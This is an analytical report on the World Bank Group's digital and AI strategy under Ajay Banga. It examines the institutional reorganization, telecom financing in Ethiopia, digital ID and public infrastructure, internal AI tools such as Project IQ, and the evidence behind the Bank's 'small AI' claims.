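# The World Bank Group's digital and AI strategy under Ajay Banga

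## How the World Bank Group reorganized its digital work

The World Bank Group (the Bank) lends to the governments of developing countries, invests in their companies and advises on policy. Its member governments own and direct it, according to *World Bank Group Basics* (2026), a primer from the Bank Information Center, a non-profit that monitors the Bank. Ajay Banga, who used to run the payments company Mastercard, became the Bank's president in June 2023. Within about a year, he had raised digital work from a technical practice to one of five top-level departments, which the Bank calls verticals because each covers one subject across every region. The department is now called "Digital and AI".

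### Four institutions and one president

Four of the World Bank Group's five institutions matter for digital work. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends to middle-income governments and creditworthy poorer ones. The International Development Association (IDA) gives the poorest governments grants and cheap loans, partly with money that donors pledge every three years. IBRD and IDA share a staff. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to and invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures private investors against political and similar risks.

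*IDA in Focus*, a slide deck by Patchamuthu, the digital vertical's director of strategy and operations, gives an example of how IDA, IFC and MIGA work together. Ethiopia's government used to be the country's only telecom provider. IDA supported a new independent regulator and the opening of the market. IFC advised on the first full-service licenses and helped finance a new operator, Safaricom Ethiopia. MIGA issued $1 billion in guarantees.

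Each member government appoints a governor, generally its finance or development minister, and the governors meet once a year. Between meetings, they rely on 25 executive directors at headquarters. The four institutions have separate boards, but the same people usually sit on all of them, according to the World Bank. The directors approve loans, guarantees, new policies, country strategies and the administrative budget. Each member's voting power depends on its shareholding. The United States held 15.49 percent of the IBRD vote in 2024, the Congressional Research Service (2024) reported. As the only member above 15 percent, it could veto major policy decisions.

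The president has considerable control over the staff and much less over the money. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the World Bank's founding treaty, let him organize, appoint and dismiss staff "subject to the general control of the Executive Directors". He chairs the directors' meetings but votes only to break a tie. Banga could therefore create a digital vice presidency, pick its head and change reporting lines largely on his own authority. He could not approve a digital loan or set the new department's budget without the directors, and only the governors can change IBRD's capital or decide what happens to its net income.

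Banga has tied most of his changes to jobs. In *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga*, Banga (2026) told the governors in October that 1.2 billion young people would enter the job market over the next 10 to 15 years, against about 400 million expected jobs. His message in the World Bank annual report for fiscal 2024 gave similar figures, 1.2 billion and 424 million, but over 10 years, so the gap is only a rough estimate. The first pillar of the jobs strategy covers what employers need before they can hire, including digital connections, electricity, water and transport.

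### From telecoms unit to vice presidency

The Bank was doing digital work long before that work gained its present rank. Patchamuthu's timeline starts in 1995, with a unit for energy, mining, telecommunications and informatics. In 2000 the Bank renamed the unit the Global Information and Communication Technology Department and put it in IFC. In 2011 a technology department moved to the side of the Bank that lends to governments, and IFC got its own team for telecoms, media and technology investments. In 2014 the Bank put digital work and transport in a joint "global practice", its term for a worldwide pool of specialists in one field, and in 2018 it created a separate Digital Development practice. The split between public-sector and private-sector digital specialists, which Banga later set out to mend, therefore dates only from about 2011.

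Banga promised a digital vice presidency in early 2024, around the time of the Bank's first Global Digital Summit. That March, Edwards (2024) reported in *World Bank embraces digital transformation* that nobody had yet been appointed. When someone at the summit asked whether electricity for the 600 million Africans without it should come before digital work, Banga answered, "There is no tradeoff." Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan. He told Edwards that the Bank had been active in the field since 2014 and that the new push lifted this work to a "more systemic and higher level". He also asked for systematic monitoring of whether digital projects make services easier, cheaper and more efficient for the people who use them.

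The five verticals (People, Prosperity, Planet, Infrastructure and Digital) replaced the global practices in mid-2024. Patchamuthu dates the Digital vertical to July, when the Bank's digital lending portfolio was about $5.6 billion. On 30 July the World Bank (2024) named Sangbu Kim as its first Vice President for Digital Transformation, effective 3 September. Kim had spent much of his career in South Korea's government, where he worked on national technology plans, and had then worked at the telecom operator LG Uplus and at Google. His new role covered digital and data infrastructure, cybersecurity, data privacy and online government services. The Asia Business Daily's *World Bank Appoints Kim Sang-bu as Vice President for Digital Transformation* reports that he won the post in an open global competition and was the first Korean to reach that rank at the Bank. South Korea's finance ministry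 credited his appointment to the country's close relations with the Bank.

### The strategy of July 2025

A strategy for the whole group followed in July 2025. The full document does not appear to be public. What the Bank has released is a web summary, the World Bank's *Digital and AI*, and slides by its staff, of which Choi (2026), in *Small AI to Big AI*, has the clearest set. They agree on four objectives:

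- **Access:** bring connections to hard-to-reach areas and improve their quality, through shared infrastructure, cross-border fiber and private investment.
- **Affordability:** lower the price of devices and data, especially for the poorest 40 percent, by pooling demand, changing taxes, manufacturing locally and refurbishing old devices.
- **Ecosystem:** build shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, put public services on top of them, and support digital skills and start-ups.
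- **AI readiness:** help countries with data, computing power, training and national AI plans, and promote "small AI", the Bank's term for cheap, narrow tools that run on ordinary devices.

Cybersecurity, data protection, privacy and online safety are safeguards that apply to all four objectives. Choi also orders the objectives by the kind of country they suit, from access, which matters more for low-income countries, to AI readiness, which matters more for middle-income ones. This ordering is easy to overlook now that the department's name includes AI.

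The documents also describe the fourth objective differently. Slides for staff in October 2025 called it a "big bet" on small AI in agriculture, education and health. Choi and the web summary describe a broader objective that includes data centers and cloud computing. The web summary gives no budget, deadline or numerical target for any of the four objectives, so without the full text an outsider cannot tell how the Bank plans to divide its money among them or what would count as failure. Kim, in the World Bank's *Evolving to create digital pathways for all*, does repeat a numerical goal of connecting 300 million more women to broadband by 2030.

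### The Knowledge Bank

The 2024 verticals had gathered specialists from the old global practices, and the next step was to bring in IFC. Management presented the plan to staff on 9 October 2025 in *The WBG Knowledge Bank* (World Bank, 2025). Management said that IBRD and IDA kept separate global teams from IFC on the same subjects, which led to duplication in some places and gaps in others. Under the plan, each vertical would serve the entire group. Some of its managers would handle policy and regulation, including model laws and analysis. Others would help regional departments copy successful projects through government loans, IFC investments or MIGA guarantees.

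The plan divided the digital vertical into four departments. Two were existing departments with new names and narrower mandates: Digital Foundations became Digital Access, and Digital Use became Digital Public Infrastructure and Services. The other two, Digital Applications and Data and AI, were new. Management intended to form them by combining IFC teams with teams from the government-lending side, and managers ranking below director might lead them at first. The vertical would share its chief economist's office with Infrastructure.

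On this chart, Kim's post reports to the Managing Director and Chief Knowledge Officer. The World Bank appointed Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, to that job in November 2025 (World Bank, 2025). He and the managing directors for operations, IFC and MIGA jointly oversee the verticals, setting their direction and periodically reviewing their work. IFC is therefore connected to the digital vertical through staff as well as oversight. MIGA's connection is weaker because the plan moves no MIGA team into digital work, though its head helps set the direction and the vertical is supposed to support its guarantees.

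The Knowledge Bank started on 1 January 2026, with changes to personnel and budget rules due by July. The October chart is marked "proposed", so details may have changed, though Kim's and Patchamuthu's current titles match it. The merger also has a legal limit because the institutions keep their own balance sheets, accounts and governance, as GlobalCapital's *Banga's One World Bank* (2025) reported. A digital specialist may now advise on both an IDA loan and an IFC investment, but the two are still funded separately, each under its own rules.

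The new name most likely dates from the January launch. Kim was still "Vice President for Digital" when the World Bank (2025) opened a knowledge center in South Korea that December, while "Digital and AI" was already on the October chart. His official biography, the World Bank's *Sangbu Kim*, gives him the current title "as of September 2024", which is more than a year too early.

### AI inside the Bank

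The Bank's staff have had their own AI tool, mAI, since at least mid-2024. Saldinger (2024), in *Inside the World Bank’s AI strategy*, described it as proprietary and reported that the Bank wanted AI to take over repetitive tasks and leave staff more time for complex ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of its flagship study, discloses that the report's team used mAI to shorten and clarify drafts. It describes mAI as an internal interface using ChatGPT 5 and Copilot, so at least for this purpose, the tool is the Bank's own front end to commercial models. The team also labeled data with models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and it takes responsibility for all the analysis and conclusions.

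Project IQ is a more ambitious platform for procurement, the process by which governments buy the goods and works for Bank-funded projects. Slow procurement can delay a school or hospital for years. Patchamuthu, whose slides list Project IQ among the Bank's innovation award winners, says a pilot in Indonesia saved over $100 million and cut procurement delays by more than half. Michael Osborne, a procurement specialist at the Bank, gave a different account at a 2026 conference. According to The Nation (2026), a Thai newspaper, he said the first pilot was in the Pacific, where delays fell by as much as 87 percent. He also cited one project that had been stuck at 2 percent completion for years and then reached nearly 18 percent in nine months. He said the platform uses data from more than 15,000 Bank projects to flag risks, drafts terms of reference in seconds, and produces evaluation reports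 in under 30 minutes instead of months.

All of these are the Bank's own claims, and neither account includes a baseline, a comparison group or a method. "As much as 87 percent" is a best case. Drafting a document in seconds also doesn't necessarily mean the equipment is bought sooner, since officials still have to check the draft, make the decision and answer for it. The Indonesian saving in particular needs an explanation, and while there may be a good one, the slides don't include it. Osborne put the potential efficiency gain across the Bank's procurement at nearly $400 million, so if the two figures measure the same thing, a pilot in one country had already captured a quarter of it. A second award winner, a tool that scans sources such as social media for environmental and social risks around construction projects, has no reported results yet.

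The "AI Review Board" that appears in Bank publications belongs to the Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the executive directors and not to management. According to the group's *Quality first*, the board works alongside a community of analysts and evaluators, with stricter protocols for new or high-risk uses. The group also discloses its models and accuracy checks, and it may choose not to use AI for some work, such as analyzing interviews with vulnerable people. These rules apply to evaluators, and there is little public information about how the rest of the Bank reviews AI tools. A 2026 vacancy on the job board ingo.work, *AI Governance Analyst (IT Program Analyst)*, describes a post for someone to triage proposed AI uses, track their risks and prepare for audits. Some kind of process exists or is being set up, but the notice does not include who can stop a tool.

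### How outsiders judge the reorganization

Much of the skepticism comes from people who remember earlier attempts. Paul Cadario, a former Bank director, told GlobalCapital that reorganizations since the 1970s had either failed or met passive resistance until old habits returned after about five years. He did not go as far as predicting that Banga's would fail. An unnamed official replied that client countries would see the benefit, because a single representative for IFC and the institutions that lend to governments would improve coordination there.

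*Setting the Stage*, a blog post on the Knowledge Bank by the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), describes a 2014 reform that created two joint departments with IFC, both since disbanded. The reform improved collaboration between regions within a sector but made collaboration between sectors harder. IEG doubts that a new structure alone will help, because IFC and the government lenders differ in mandate, pace and how they measure success. It finds that joint teams on projects have often worked. Ethiopia fits that finding, since Safaricom Ethiopia won its license in 2021, three years before a digital vertical existed.

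The harshest criticism comes from the Center for Global Development (2026), in a piece published before the Bank's spring meetings in April. The Center calls the reorganization opaque and damaging, and compares it to former president Jim Kim's "One World Bank Group" model, which his successor, David Malpass, wound down. It cites an internal survey in which only 40 percent of staff saw a culture of openness and trust. It admits that some of its complaints rest on rumor, and it praises Banga's earlier work on cutting project preparation times. It also compares project ratings in the poorest countries, where 46 percent of IFC's projects are rated satisfactory, against 86 percent of IDA's. The gap is less damning than it looks, because a private company can fail commercially in ways that a government program cannot.

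None of these critics examined the digital vertical by itself, but one of their arguments applies to it. Those at the Center for Global Development fear that a merger on IFC's terms would put private deals ahead of public policy, and they name telecommunications among the sectors where this has already happened. They argue that IFC prefers investments that come with tax breaks and exclusive rights. A government that wants cheap internet access usually needs more competitors and fewer such privileges. Under the October plan, one vice president oversees both the staff who advise governments on telecom rules and the staff who help IFC invest in telecom operators.

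## Financing for internet access and digital public infrastructure

More than 3 billion people in low- and middle-income countries do not use the internet, yet only 228 million lack broadband coverage, according to Patchamuthu's slides. People with coverage often stay offline because of the price of data, a lack of digital skills or the cost of a phone. Even entry-level devices are too expensive for 2.9 billion people. Where there is no network, a lack of money alone is seldom the main reason, according to *Access*, the World Bank's summary of its approach. Operators avoid poor and thinly populated areas because they expect little revenue there, and weak regulation or limited competition can slow them further. The Bank therefore tries to combine financing with changes to telecom rules.

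The Bank's counts of people offline differ. *Access* puts the number offline in 2025 at roughly 2.7 billion, about a third of the world's population, while other Bank publications have used 2.6 billion and 2.2 billion. A worldwide total cannot be smaller than the total for low- and middle-income countries, so Patchamuthu's figure must come from an earlier year or a different definition of internet use. The differences between these counts are therefore a poor measure of progress.

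### Four routes for the money

IBRD or IDA money can pay for specific items, such as internet connections for schools, or go into a government's general budget as a policy loan after the government adopts reforms agreed with the Bank. IFC investments go to private operators. A MIGA guarantee pays out only if a covered risk occurs, so the amount guaranteed is not a measure of spending.

The opening of Ethiopia's telecom market involved all four. The government announced in June 2018 that it would end the monopoly of the state operator, Ethio Telecom. That October, the Bank approved a $1.2 billion policy operation, half loan and half grant, for broad economic reforms. Hettinger's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, IEG's check on the Bank's own account of the program, lists the conditions. The second installment depended on three further reforms, including a decision by Ethiopia's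 Council of Ministers to set up an independent telecom regulator. A second operation, worth $500 million, followed in March 2020. Before it, the prime minister had to appoint the regulator's board, and the regulator had to consult the public on how to select new operators. Only two of the program's 18 conditions concerned telecoms, so it would be wrong to count the whole $1.7 billion as digital finance.

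IDA also financed three digital projects directly: $170 million for the regulator, connectivity and other foundations, $110 million for regional integration and $350 million for digital ID (World Bank, *Empowering Ethiopians by Laying the Digital Foundations for Economic Growth*, 2025).

In January 2020, Ethiopia's finance ministry hired IFC to design and run the sale of new telecom licenses. IFC's *Ethiopia* (2022), a brief on the project, lists work that includes valuing the radio spectrum, modeling a new operator's business and drafting the license terms, with obligations on coverage and quality. In May 2021, a consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom won a 15-year license for $850 million. The government rejected a $600 million offer from the South African operator MTN as too low, according to TeleGeography's *All Change in Ethiopia*. Safaricom Ethiopia started commercial service in October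 2022.

IFC then agreed to buy $157.4 million of shares in the winning consortium and lend Safaricom Ethiopia $100 million, according to AVCA's *IFC announces investment in Safaricom Ethiopia*. (The World Bank's results brief puts IFC's equity at $1.5 billion, which appears to be a tenfold error.) Some of the Bank's critics worry about this overlap between advice and investment. The large gap between the two bids makes favoritism an unlikely explanation for the award, but an adviser that may later invest in a bidder still has an interest in the terms of the license.

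MIGA came last, issuing $1 billion of ten-year guarantees on 31 March 2023 to four of the consortium's shareholders: Safaricom, Vodacom, Vodafone and British International Investment. IDA's Private Sector Window, a pool of IDA money that supports private deals in the poorest countries, provided a "first-loss" layer, which covers the first $76 million of any claims MIGA has to pay. MIGA bears the losses beyond that. MIGA's *Safaricom Telecommunications Ethiopia* puts the subsidy at less than 0.2 percent of the project's cost, which is less than $16 million on an $8 billion network plan.

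The investors had won the license 22 months before the guarantees and had already opened for business, which complicates the claim that the guarantees brought them in. They may have bid expecting guarantees, and the guarantees may have made them willing to keep spending, but the Bank's strongest evidence is for its work before the auction.

IEG's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* summarizes an earlier evaluation of the Private Sector Window. The evaluation found that the window had helped IFC and MIGA enter new markets without distorting competition. It also recommended better modeling of the risk in first-loss guarantees and regular reporting of the window's profits and losses.

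### What changed in Ethiopia

Patchamuthu reports 4.1 million new broadband subscriptions, better service for 10 million existing subscribers and a 90 percent fall in the price of mobile data bundles. The World Bank's results brief counts at least 4 million new internet users between 2020 and 2024, which raised the share of Ethiopians online from 15 to 19 percent. In 2022, IFC had expected high-speed mobile penetration to rise from 6 percent to 98 percent within three to five years. The shortfall is too large to be explained by the difference between penetration and use. More than 40 million Ethiopians still had no 4G coverage when the Bank assessed the market in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Ethiopia must pursue telecoms reforms to advance digital inclusion*.

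The Bank is only partly responsible for the fall in prices. Ethio Telecom cut mobile data prices by 43 percent in August 2018, two months before the first policy loan and four years before it had a competitor. *Ethiopia slashes telecom, internet tariffs* (Woldie 2018) suggested that the company was preparing for competition. If so, the reform was already working, but that first cut was mainly a result of the government's announcement. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, attributes the longer decline largely to Ethio Telecom's own reductions, according to IT News Africa's *Ethiopia Telecom Data Prices Under Scrutiny as Operators Adjust Tariffs* (2025).

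Exchange rates may also have inflated the 90 percent figure. The Kenyan Wall Street reported that Ethiopia's currency, the birr, fell from 55 to 138 per US dollar between 2024 and 2025. At those rates, a bundle with a constant price in birr would become 60 percent cheaper in dollars. Neither the slides nor the results brief specifies which currency was used to calculate the figure. Both operators raised some data prices in December 2025, though Ethio Telecom kept the prices of 38 common bundles unchanged.

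The case for crediting competition with the improvement in networks is stronger. WeeTracker's *Ethio telecom Vs. Safaricom* (2025) reported that the Bank's 2025 assessment called Safaricom a "catalyst for change" that had helped to double 4G coverage since 2021. The Bank helped create the regulator and the auction that let Safaricom in, so it deserves some of the credit. None of these sources estimates how many Ethiopians would have come online anyway.

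The competition is not secure either. Safaricom Ethiopia lost $325 million in 2024 on revenue of $53.6 million. The assessment found that Ethio Telecom, which had paid no comparable license fee, was selling calls for less than the regulated charge for connecting them to another network, and it reported accusations that the company blocked Safaricom's apps. MIGA's guarantees do not cover ordinary commercial losses, so the shareholders, including IFC, bear them. Mulugeta, a consultant at the Centre for African Leadership Studies, argued that the Bank's praise for falling tariffs and rising use obscured two failed attempts at privatization and a struggling new entrant.

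IEG gave a mixed verdict in its Ethiopia country evaluation (World Bank, 2026). It counted private competition in telecoms among the policy program's most notable successes. One gigabyte of data a month came to cost 1.27 percent of GDP per person, below the program's ceiling of 5 percent. But the government issued two licenses instead of the planned three, an auction in late 2023 drew no bidders, and Ethio Telecom remained in state hands. The position of Safaricom, a private operator, has improved since. It had 15.4 million customers in Ethiopia by September 2026, and its service revenue there over six months was 71.6 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

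### The wider portfolio

Patchamuthu's 2026 slides give the newest total for the Bank's digital portfolio, $4.98 billion in 42 active projects across 38 countries, but this covers only IDA. *Message from Ajay Banga* (Banga 2024) gives $5.6 billion for June 2024. That figure appears to include IBRD loans to middle-income countries, so the lower total does not mean that the portfolio has shrunk. Another 206 IDA projects, in 65 countries, have digital components. A patient database in a health project would be an example. The slides give no amount for those components, so the Bank's total digital spending is larger than either figure by an unknown margin.

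The digital portfolio is the sum of commitments that the Bank made over several years and has not yet closed, so it cannot be compared directly with the Bank's annual financing, which was about $120 billion in the year to June 2026. If a typical project stays open for six years, a $5 billion portfolio represents new commitments of only around $800 million a year. Calculating digital work's share of annual financing would require the digital commitments approved in that same year by the same institutions.

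Under IDA21, the Bank has promised to support 50 countries in expanding broadband, "foundational digital platforms" such as ID systems, or both. A country can therefore count toward the target without gaining any new internet access. The target also measures support rather than results. IDA has digital projects in 38 countries, 12 short of the target, but it may already have passed 50 if the digital components of other projects also count.

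### Electricity and private money

Cell towers and phones need electricity, so where digital projects can work will depend partly on Mission 300, a pledge by the Bank and the African Development Bank to bring power to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. Mission 300 is an energy program, so its funding does not belong in the digital totals. If it meets its target, it will reach about half of the 600 million Africans who lack electricity.

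Private money is also scarce in the countries that need it most. Banga told the governors in October 2026 that the Bank had mobilized $112 billion of private capital in the past year, up from about $35 billion in the year to June 2022. In low-income countries, the figure stayed at roughly $3 billion, less than 3 percent of the total, and that money covers every sector. Safaricom's plan for Ethiopia, $8 billion over ten years, averages $800 million a year, so the entire $3 billion would fund a year's spending on fewer than four such networks.

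In most low-income countries, public money will have to cover more of the cost. In Niger, for example, IDA is financing rural mobile connections, digital ID and financial services, and the program has set up 123 village centers for digital transactions and training. Zawya reported in May 2026 that MIGA, which wants to attract more investors, planned to more than double its annual guarantees in Africa, to $6.4 billion, within three and a half years. Digital connectivity is one of its targets, but MIGA did not say how much of the $6.4 billion would support it. Guarantees also depend on investors who already see a profitable business, and many rural areas lack one.

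### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) has three basic parts. A digital ID lets people prove who they are, a payment system moves money between any two accounts, and a data exchange lets one agency check a record that another holds. With all three, a welfare office could confirm an applicant's identity, look up her children's birth records and pay her by phone, without asking for paper copies. The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Services* compares these systems to highways and bridges, because many public and private services can share them.

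According to the Bank, about 800 million people have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no access to an official digital ID. The larger figure includes people who have a valid paper card but no access to a digital ID, so it overstates how many people cannot prove who they are.

Ethiopia's digital ID, Fayda, had reached about 13 million people by early 2025, against a target of 90 million. Ethio Telecom is a major partner in the rollout. The country's payment systems have grown faster. Telebirr, Ethio Telecom's mobile money service, has more than 56 million users, but the Bank's 2025 assessment found that it did not connect properly with M-Pesa, Safaricom's rival service. Ethiopia therefore lacks the shared payment network that DPI is supposed to provide.

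The best-known objections to such systems predate Banga's digital vertical. New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, in *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022), argued that the Bank and its partners were promoting IDs designed for transactions, with too little concern for legal status. It warned that people who could not register might lose access to essential services, and said there was little evidence for the promised benefits. Human Rights Watch, in *Automated Neglect* (2023), examined a Bank-financed cash program in Jordan that used an algorithm to rank families by estimated poverty. It found that factors such as owning a car or using more electricity could make a poor family look better off than it was, and urged universal benefits instead.

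Supporters of targeting usually argue that a limited budget can give each poor family more if the money does not go to everyone. That holds only if the ranking of families is reasonably accurate and people can correct mistakes. The World Bank now accepts part of the broader criticism, acknowledging that weak privacy protection can undermine trust and that digital services risk reproducing existing inequalities. It offers governments help with privacy law, cybersecurity and technical standards. Its summary includes no promise of a paper alternative for people without a digital ID, or of an appeal for people an algorithm rejects.

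Ethiopia has since adopted some of the legal protections, passing a digital ID law in 2023 and a data protection law in 2024. It has also made digital ID compulsory for access to government services, according to BuddeComm's *Ethiopia Telecoms Market Report*. With 13 million people enrolled out of a planned 90 million, that rule could cause the exclusion that the New York University report warned about, depending on how strictly officials apply it and how fast enrollment grows.

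### What the evaluators have found

IEG's review of a small project in Tonga shows how a government can get working systems that few people use. The $4.65 million grant, which ran from 2019 to 2025, paid for a link between the birth register and the national ID system, a platform for sharing data between agencies, and an improved government website. Processing times for birth and death registration fell by 79 percent. But only two service providers were using the digital ID by the end, against an original target of six. The website later reached 6,655 visits a year, against a target of 12,000.

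In 2023 the Bank halved the website target to 6,000, so a result that would have clearly missed the original target counted as a success. The project also reported 100 percent user satisfaction. According to Narimatsu's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, that score came from five responses, because the new site had opened a week before the project closed. The Bank's team rated the outcome "satisfactory", and IEG lowered it to "moderately satisfactory". The delays had good reasons, including the pandemic and the 2022 volcanic eruption and tsunami, but they left the team little time to learn whether the services helped anyone.

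Tonga's experience is also relevant to the rights debate. Its privacy law took effect only in December 2025, after the ID system was in use. Because of the system's privacy protections, evaluators could not learn how many of its users were women. Protecting data can make it harder to find out whom a service excludes, unless the designers plan for both from the start.

The closest evidence on digital payments is IEG's evaluation of the Bank's financial inclusion work. It found substantial progress, including a shift toward digital services, but also that many underserved groups remained excluded and that the effect on poverty was unclear.

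The list of recent and planned evaluations from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) includes no completed study of the digital portfolio as a whole. IEG proposes to evaluate digital public infrastructure and digital services in the year ending June 2028, and connectivity and affordability during the three years after that. IDA21 ends in June 2028, so the connectivity study will come too late to change how the Bank carries out its 50-country promise.

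## Small AI: definition, projects and evidence

Ajay Banga presents small AI as something poorer countries can use now, before they have the power plants, data centers and specialists that the largest AI models need. He made much the same case in Davos in January 2026, in Singapore in May and in Bangkok in October. The Bank's definition of small AI has varied more, and some versions would exclude the tools with the best trial results.

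### Banga's argument

In Davos, Banga told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, need a lot of computing power, electricity, data and skilled staff. He said very few countries outside the developed world have all four, with India and China as possible exceptions. At Columbia University in October, he added capital to the list, according to IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026). In his Bangkok speech, Banga told the governors that these needs put the most advanced models "beyond many developing countries' immediate reach".

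Banga's alternative is narrow AI applications. In Singapore, he described a rural clinic in Indonesia that has a nurse but no doctor of its own. The nurse photographs a patient's rash and sends the picture to a doctor who serves ten clinics, and the doctor runs it through a simple AI app. The patient gets an ointment or a referral to a regional hospital. His other regular example is a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, India, who photographs a diseased leaf. Both tools supply scarce expertise, so in his view they raise output and incomes without replacing anyone. He told NDTV that small AI had "no negative job consequences, only positive".

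Banga's list of requirements mixes what a country needs to train or host a large model with what people need to use one. Training or hosting a large model requires data centers and a lot of power, but anyone with a phone and a connection can use one hosted abroad. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of its use, so Banga's point is much stronger for them.

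Banga answers this in the transcript of the Singapore event, the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*. He said people assume that data will always cross borders freely, so companies in five countries can serve all the others, but he expects governments to start treating data as a matter of national security. That concern is serious for medical or tax records, but less so for a picture of a leaf.

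Small AI may need less infrastructure than a data center, but its users still need electricity to charge their phones. The moderator in Singapore asked how it could spread in Africa when so many people there lack power. Banga agreed that power had to come first, and said Mission 300 had reached 50 million people so far. Stan (2026) reported in *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries* that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar point in Bangkok.

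### What "small" refers to

According to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026), Banga said in Bangkok that the term "small AI" came from a meeting of the Jobs Council, an advisory group that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, co-chairs. The fullest definition, in Choi's slides, is that small AI consists of simple models that perform narrow tasks and can run on phones, laptops and other "edge devices", which do their own computing. Because of this, sensitive data can stay on the phone and users don't have to wait for a distant server to respond, which are two of the advantages Choi lists. Big AI learns from massive datasets and usually runs in the cloud.

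The same slides then list "thin-client" AI as a way to deploy small AI. With this setup, the phone only passes requests to a cloud server and displays the replies, so both advantages disappear. *World Development Report 2026* also counts advice by text message or voice call to basic phones as small AI. A basic phone cannot run a modern AI model, so the computing must happen elsewhere.

The label covers a wide range of tools, as three examples show. InkubaLM is a language model for Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. It has 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which many smartphones can hold. But InkubaLM can translate, judge the sentiment of a text and generate answers, so it is not especially narrow. Choi reports that it translates about as well as larger models and outperforms many of them at judging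 sentiment. It sometimes answers in the wrong language, and its answers can be inaccurate or illogical.

Plantix, a crop app, identifies a pest or disease from a photograph and suggests a remedy. Agricultural workers, students and farmers in India helped label the pictures used to train it. Users upload their photos, which suggests that at least some of the processing happens off the phone.

The third tool, Rori, is a mathematics tutor from the school operator Rising Academies. Students in Ghana use it through WhatsApp. Its task is narrow and it works on cheap phones, but it runs on a server, so students need an internet connection to use it.

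"Small" therefore refers most consistently to the task, then to the user's device, and does not reliably indicate the size of the model. Banga used the term similarly in Singapore, where he simply called small AI "applications". This looser meaning is defensible, but under it the Bank cannot promise privacy or offline use for small AI in general. For example, a World Bank blog post recommends designing tools to work offline but also building on networks such as WhatsApp, which needs a connection to send messages.

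Banga and other Bank officials often cite local languages as a reason to prefer small AI, while Choi's comparison of small and large models lists better multilingual support among the strengths of large ones. Both can be true, because a large model may handle more languages overall and still be poor at isiXhosa. A government therefore has to test models in the languages its citizens speak.

### The four Cs and the three steps

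The Bank groups what a country needs for AI under four Cs, which also frame its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Connectivity covers broadband, power and affordable devices. Compute is processing power on site, in the cloud or on the device. Context means local data that represents the people who will use a tool, and competency runs from basic digital skills to advanced technical training. Choi adds responsible AI as a fifth element. She acknowledges in her slides that even small AI applications cannot function without reliable electricity and internet, which appears to conflict with her inclusion of offline tools in the definition.

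As a checklist, the four Cs are useful, but they do not tell a finance minister what to buy first. *World Development Report 2026* offers a sequence in which each step costs more and takes more skill than the one before:

- **Adopt:** use AI tools that already exist, for example to help doctors with diagnosis or farmers with crop decisions.
- **Adapt:** change the tools to suit local languages, data and institutions. Advice might come by voice call for people who cannot read.
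- **Advance:** build frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which the Bank considers unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

The Bank expects the largest benefits to come from adapting AI. It also thinks ordinary foundations, such as electricity, schools and a workable business environment, arguably matter more than digital ones. This advice is broader than Banga's speeches suggest, because it also covers large models. For example, a ministry that buys access to a large foreign model and adjusts it for local teachers has adopted and adapted AI.

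### Estimates of the effect on jobs

According to *World Development Report 2026*, AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs in which AI could raise productivity, at 16.2 percent in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in high-income countries. These shares don't measure the size of the productivity gain, which could be anything from ten minutes saved a week to a doubling of a worker's productivity.

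Estimates of this kind usually start with researchers rating how well AI could do each task in an occupation. They use the ratings to decide whether AI would mostly replace or mostly help the people who do that work, then use labor surveys to count how many people hold each job. Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk because they have fewer office clerks and more farmers and street vendors. The method describes what AI could do to today's jobs but cannot predict when employers will act. It also leaves out jobs that never reach a poor country because a foreign company automated the work instead of outsourcing it.

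At Columbia, Banga described a wider gap, saying that large language models could affect up to one-third of jobs in rich countries, a single-digit percentage in middle-income countries and none in low-income ones. The one-third figure is close to the sum of the two high-income shares, 32.9 percent. The same sum for low- and middle-income countries is 20.7 percent. If that is where his figures come from, he counted both kinds of effect in rich countries and only automation in poorer ones. On automation alone, the risk in rich countries is about three times that in poorer ones, a large difference but much smaller than the one he described.

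Others in Bangkok were less reassuring. Georgieva warned that AI would eventually change or eliminate 40 percent of jobs worldwide, a broader category than automation, and that young people would suffer most as entry-level work disappeared. Tharman argued that economic growth did not guarantee new or better jobs. Banga said that job losses from large language models were possible but unproven. He considered slow adoption the greater risk for developing countries and asked governments to collect better labor-market data, according to China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026). That request is sensible, but it makes his January promise about small AI look premature, because he would need those data to support it.

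### What the trials measured

*Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a short World Bank brief, says that lightweight AI tutors have produced learning gains comparable to an extra year of schooling. It names no study, but the claim closely matches an evaluation of the AI tutor Rori. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues followed about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools in Ghana. Some schools added two 30-minute Rori sessions a week for eight months, while the others continued with their normal mathematics lessons.

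Students with the tutor improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely students' results vary). If progress follows a normal distribution, the average student with Rori made more progress than about 64 percent of the comparison group. That is a large effect for a cheap tool. But the researchers called the evaluation preliminary, and they assigned whole schools to each group, so a few unusually good or bad schools could shift the result. Rori's students also spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, so the evaluation cannot separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of more practice.

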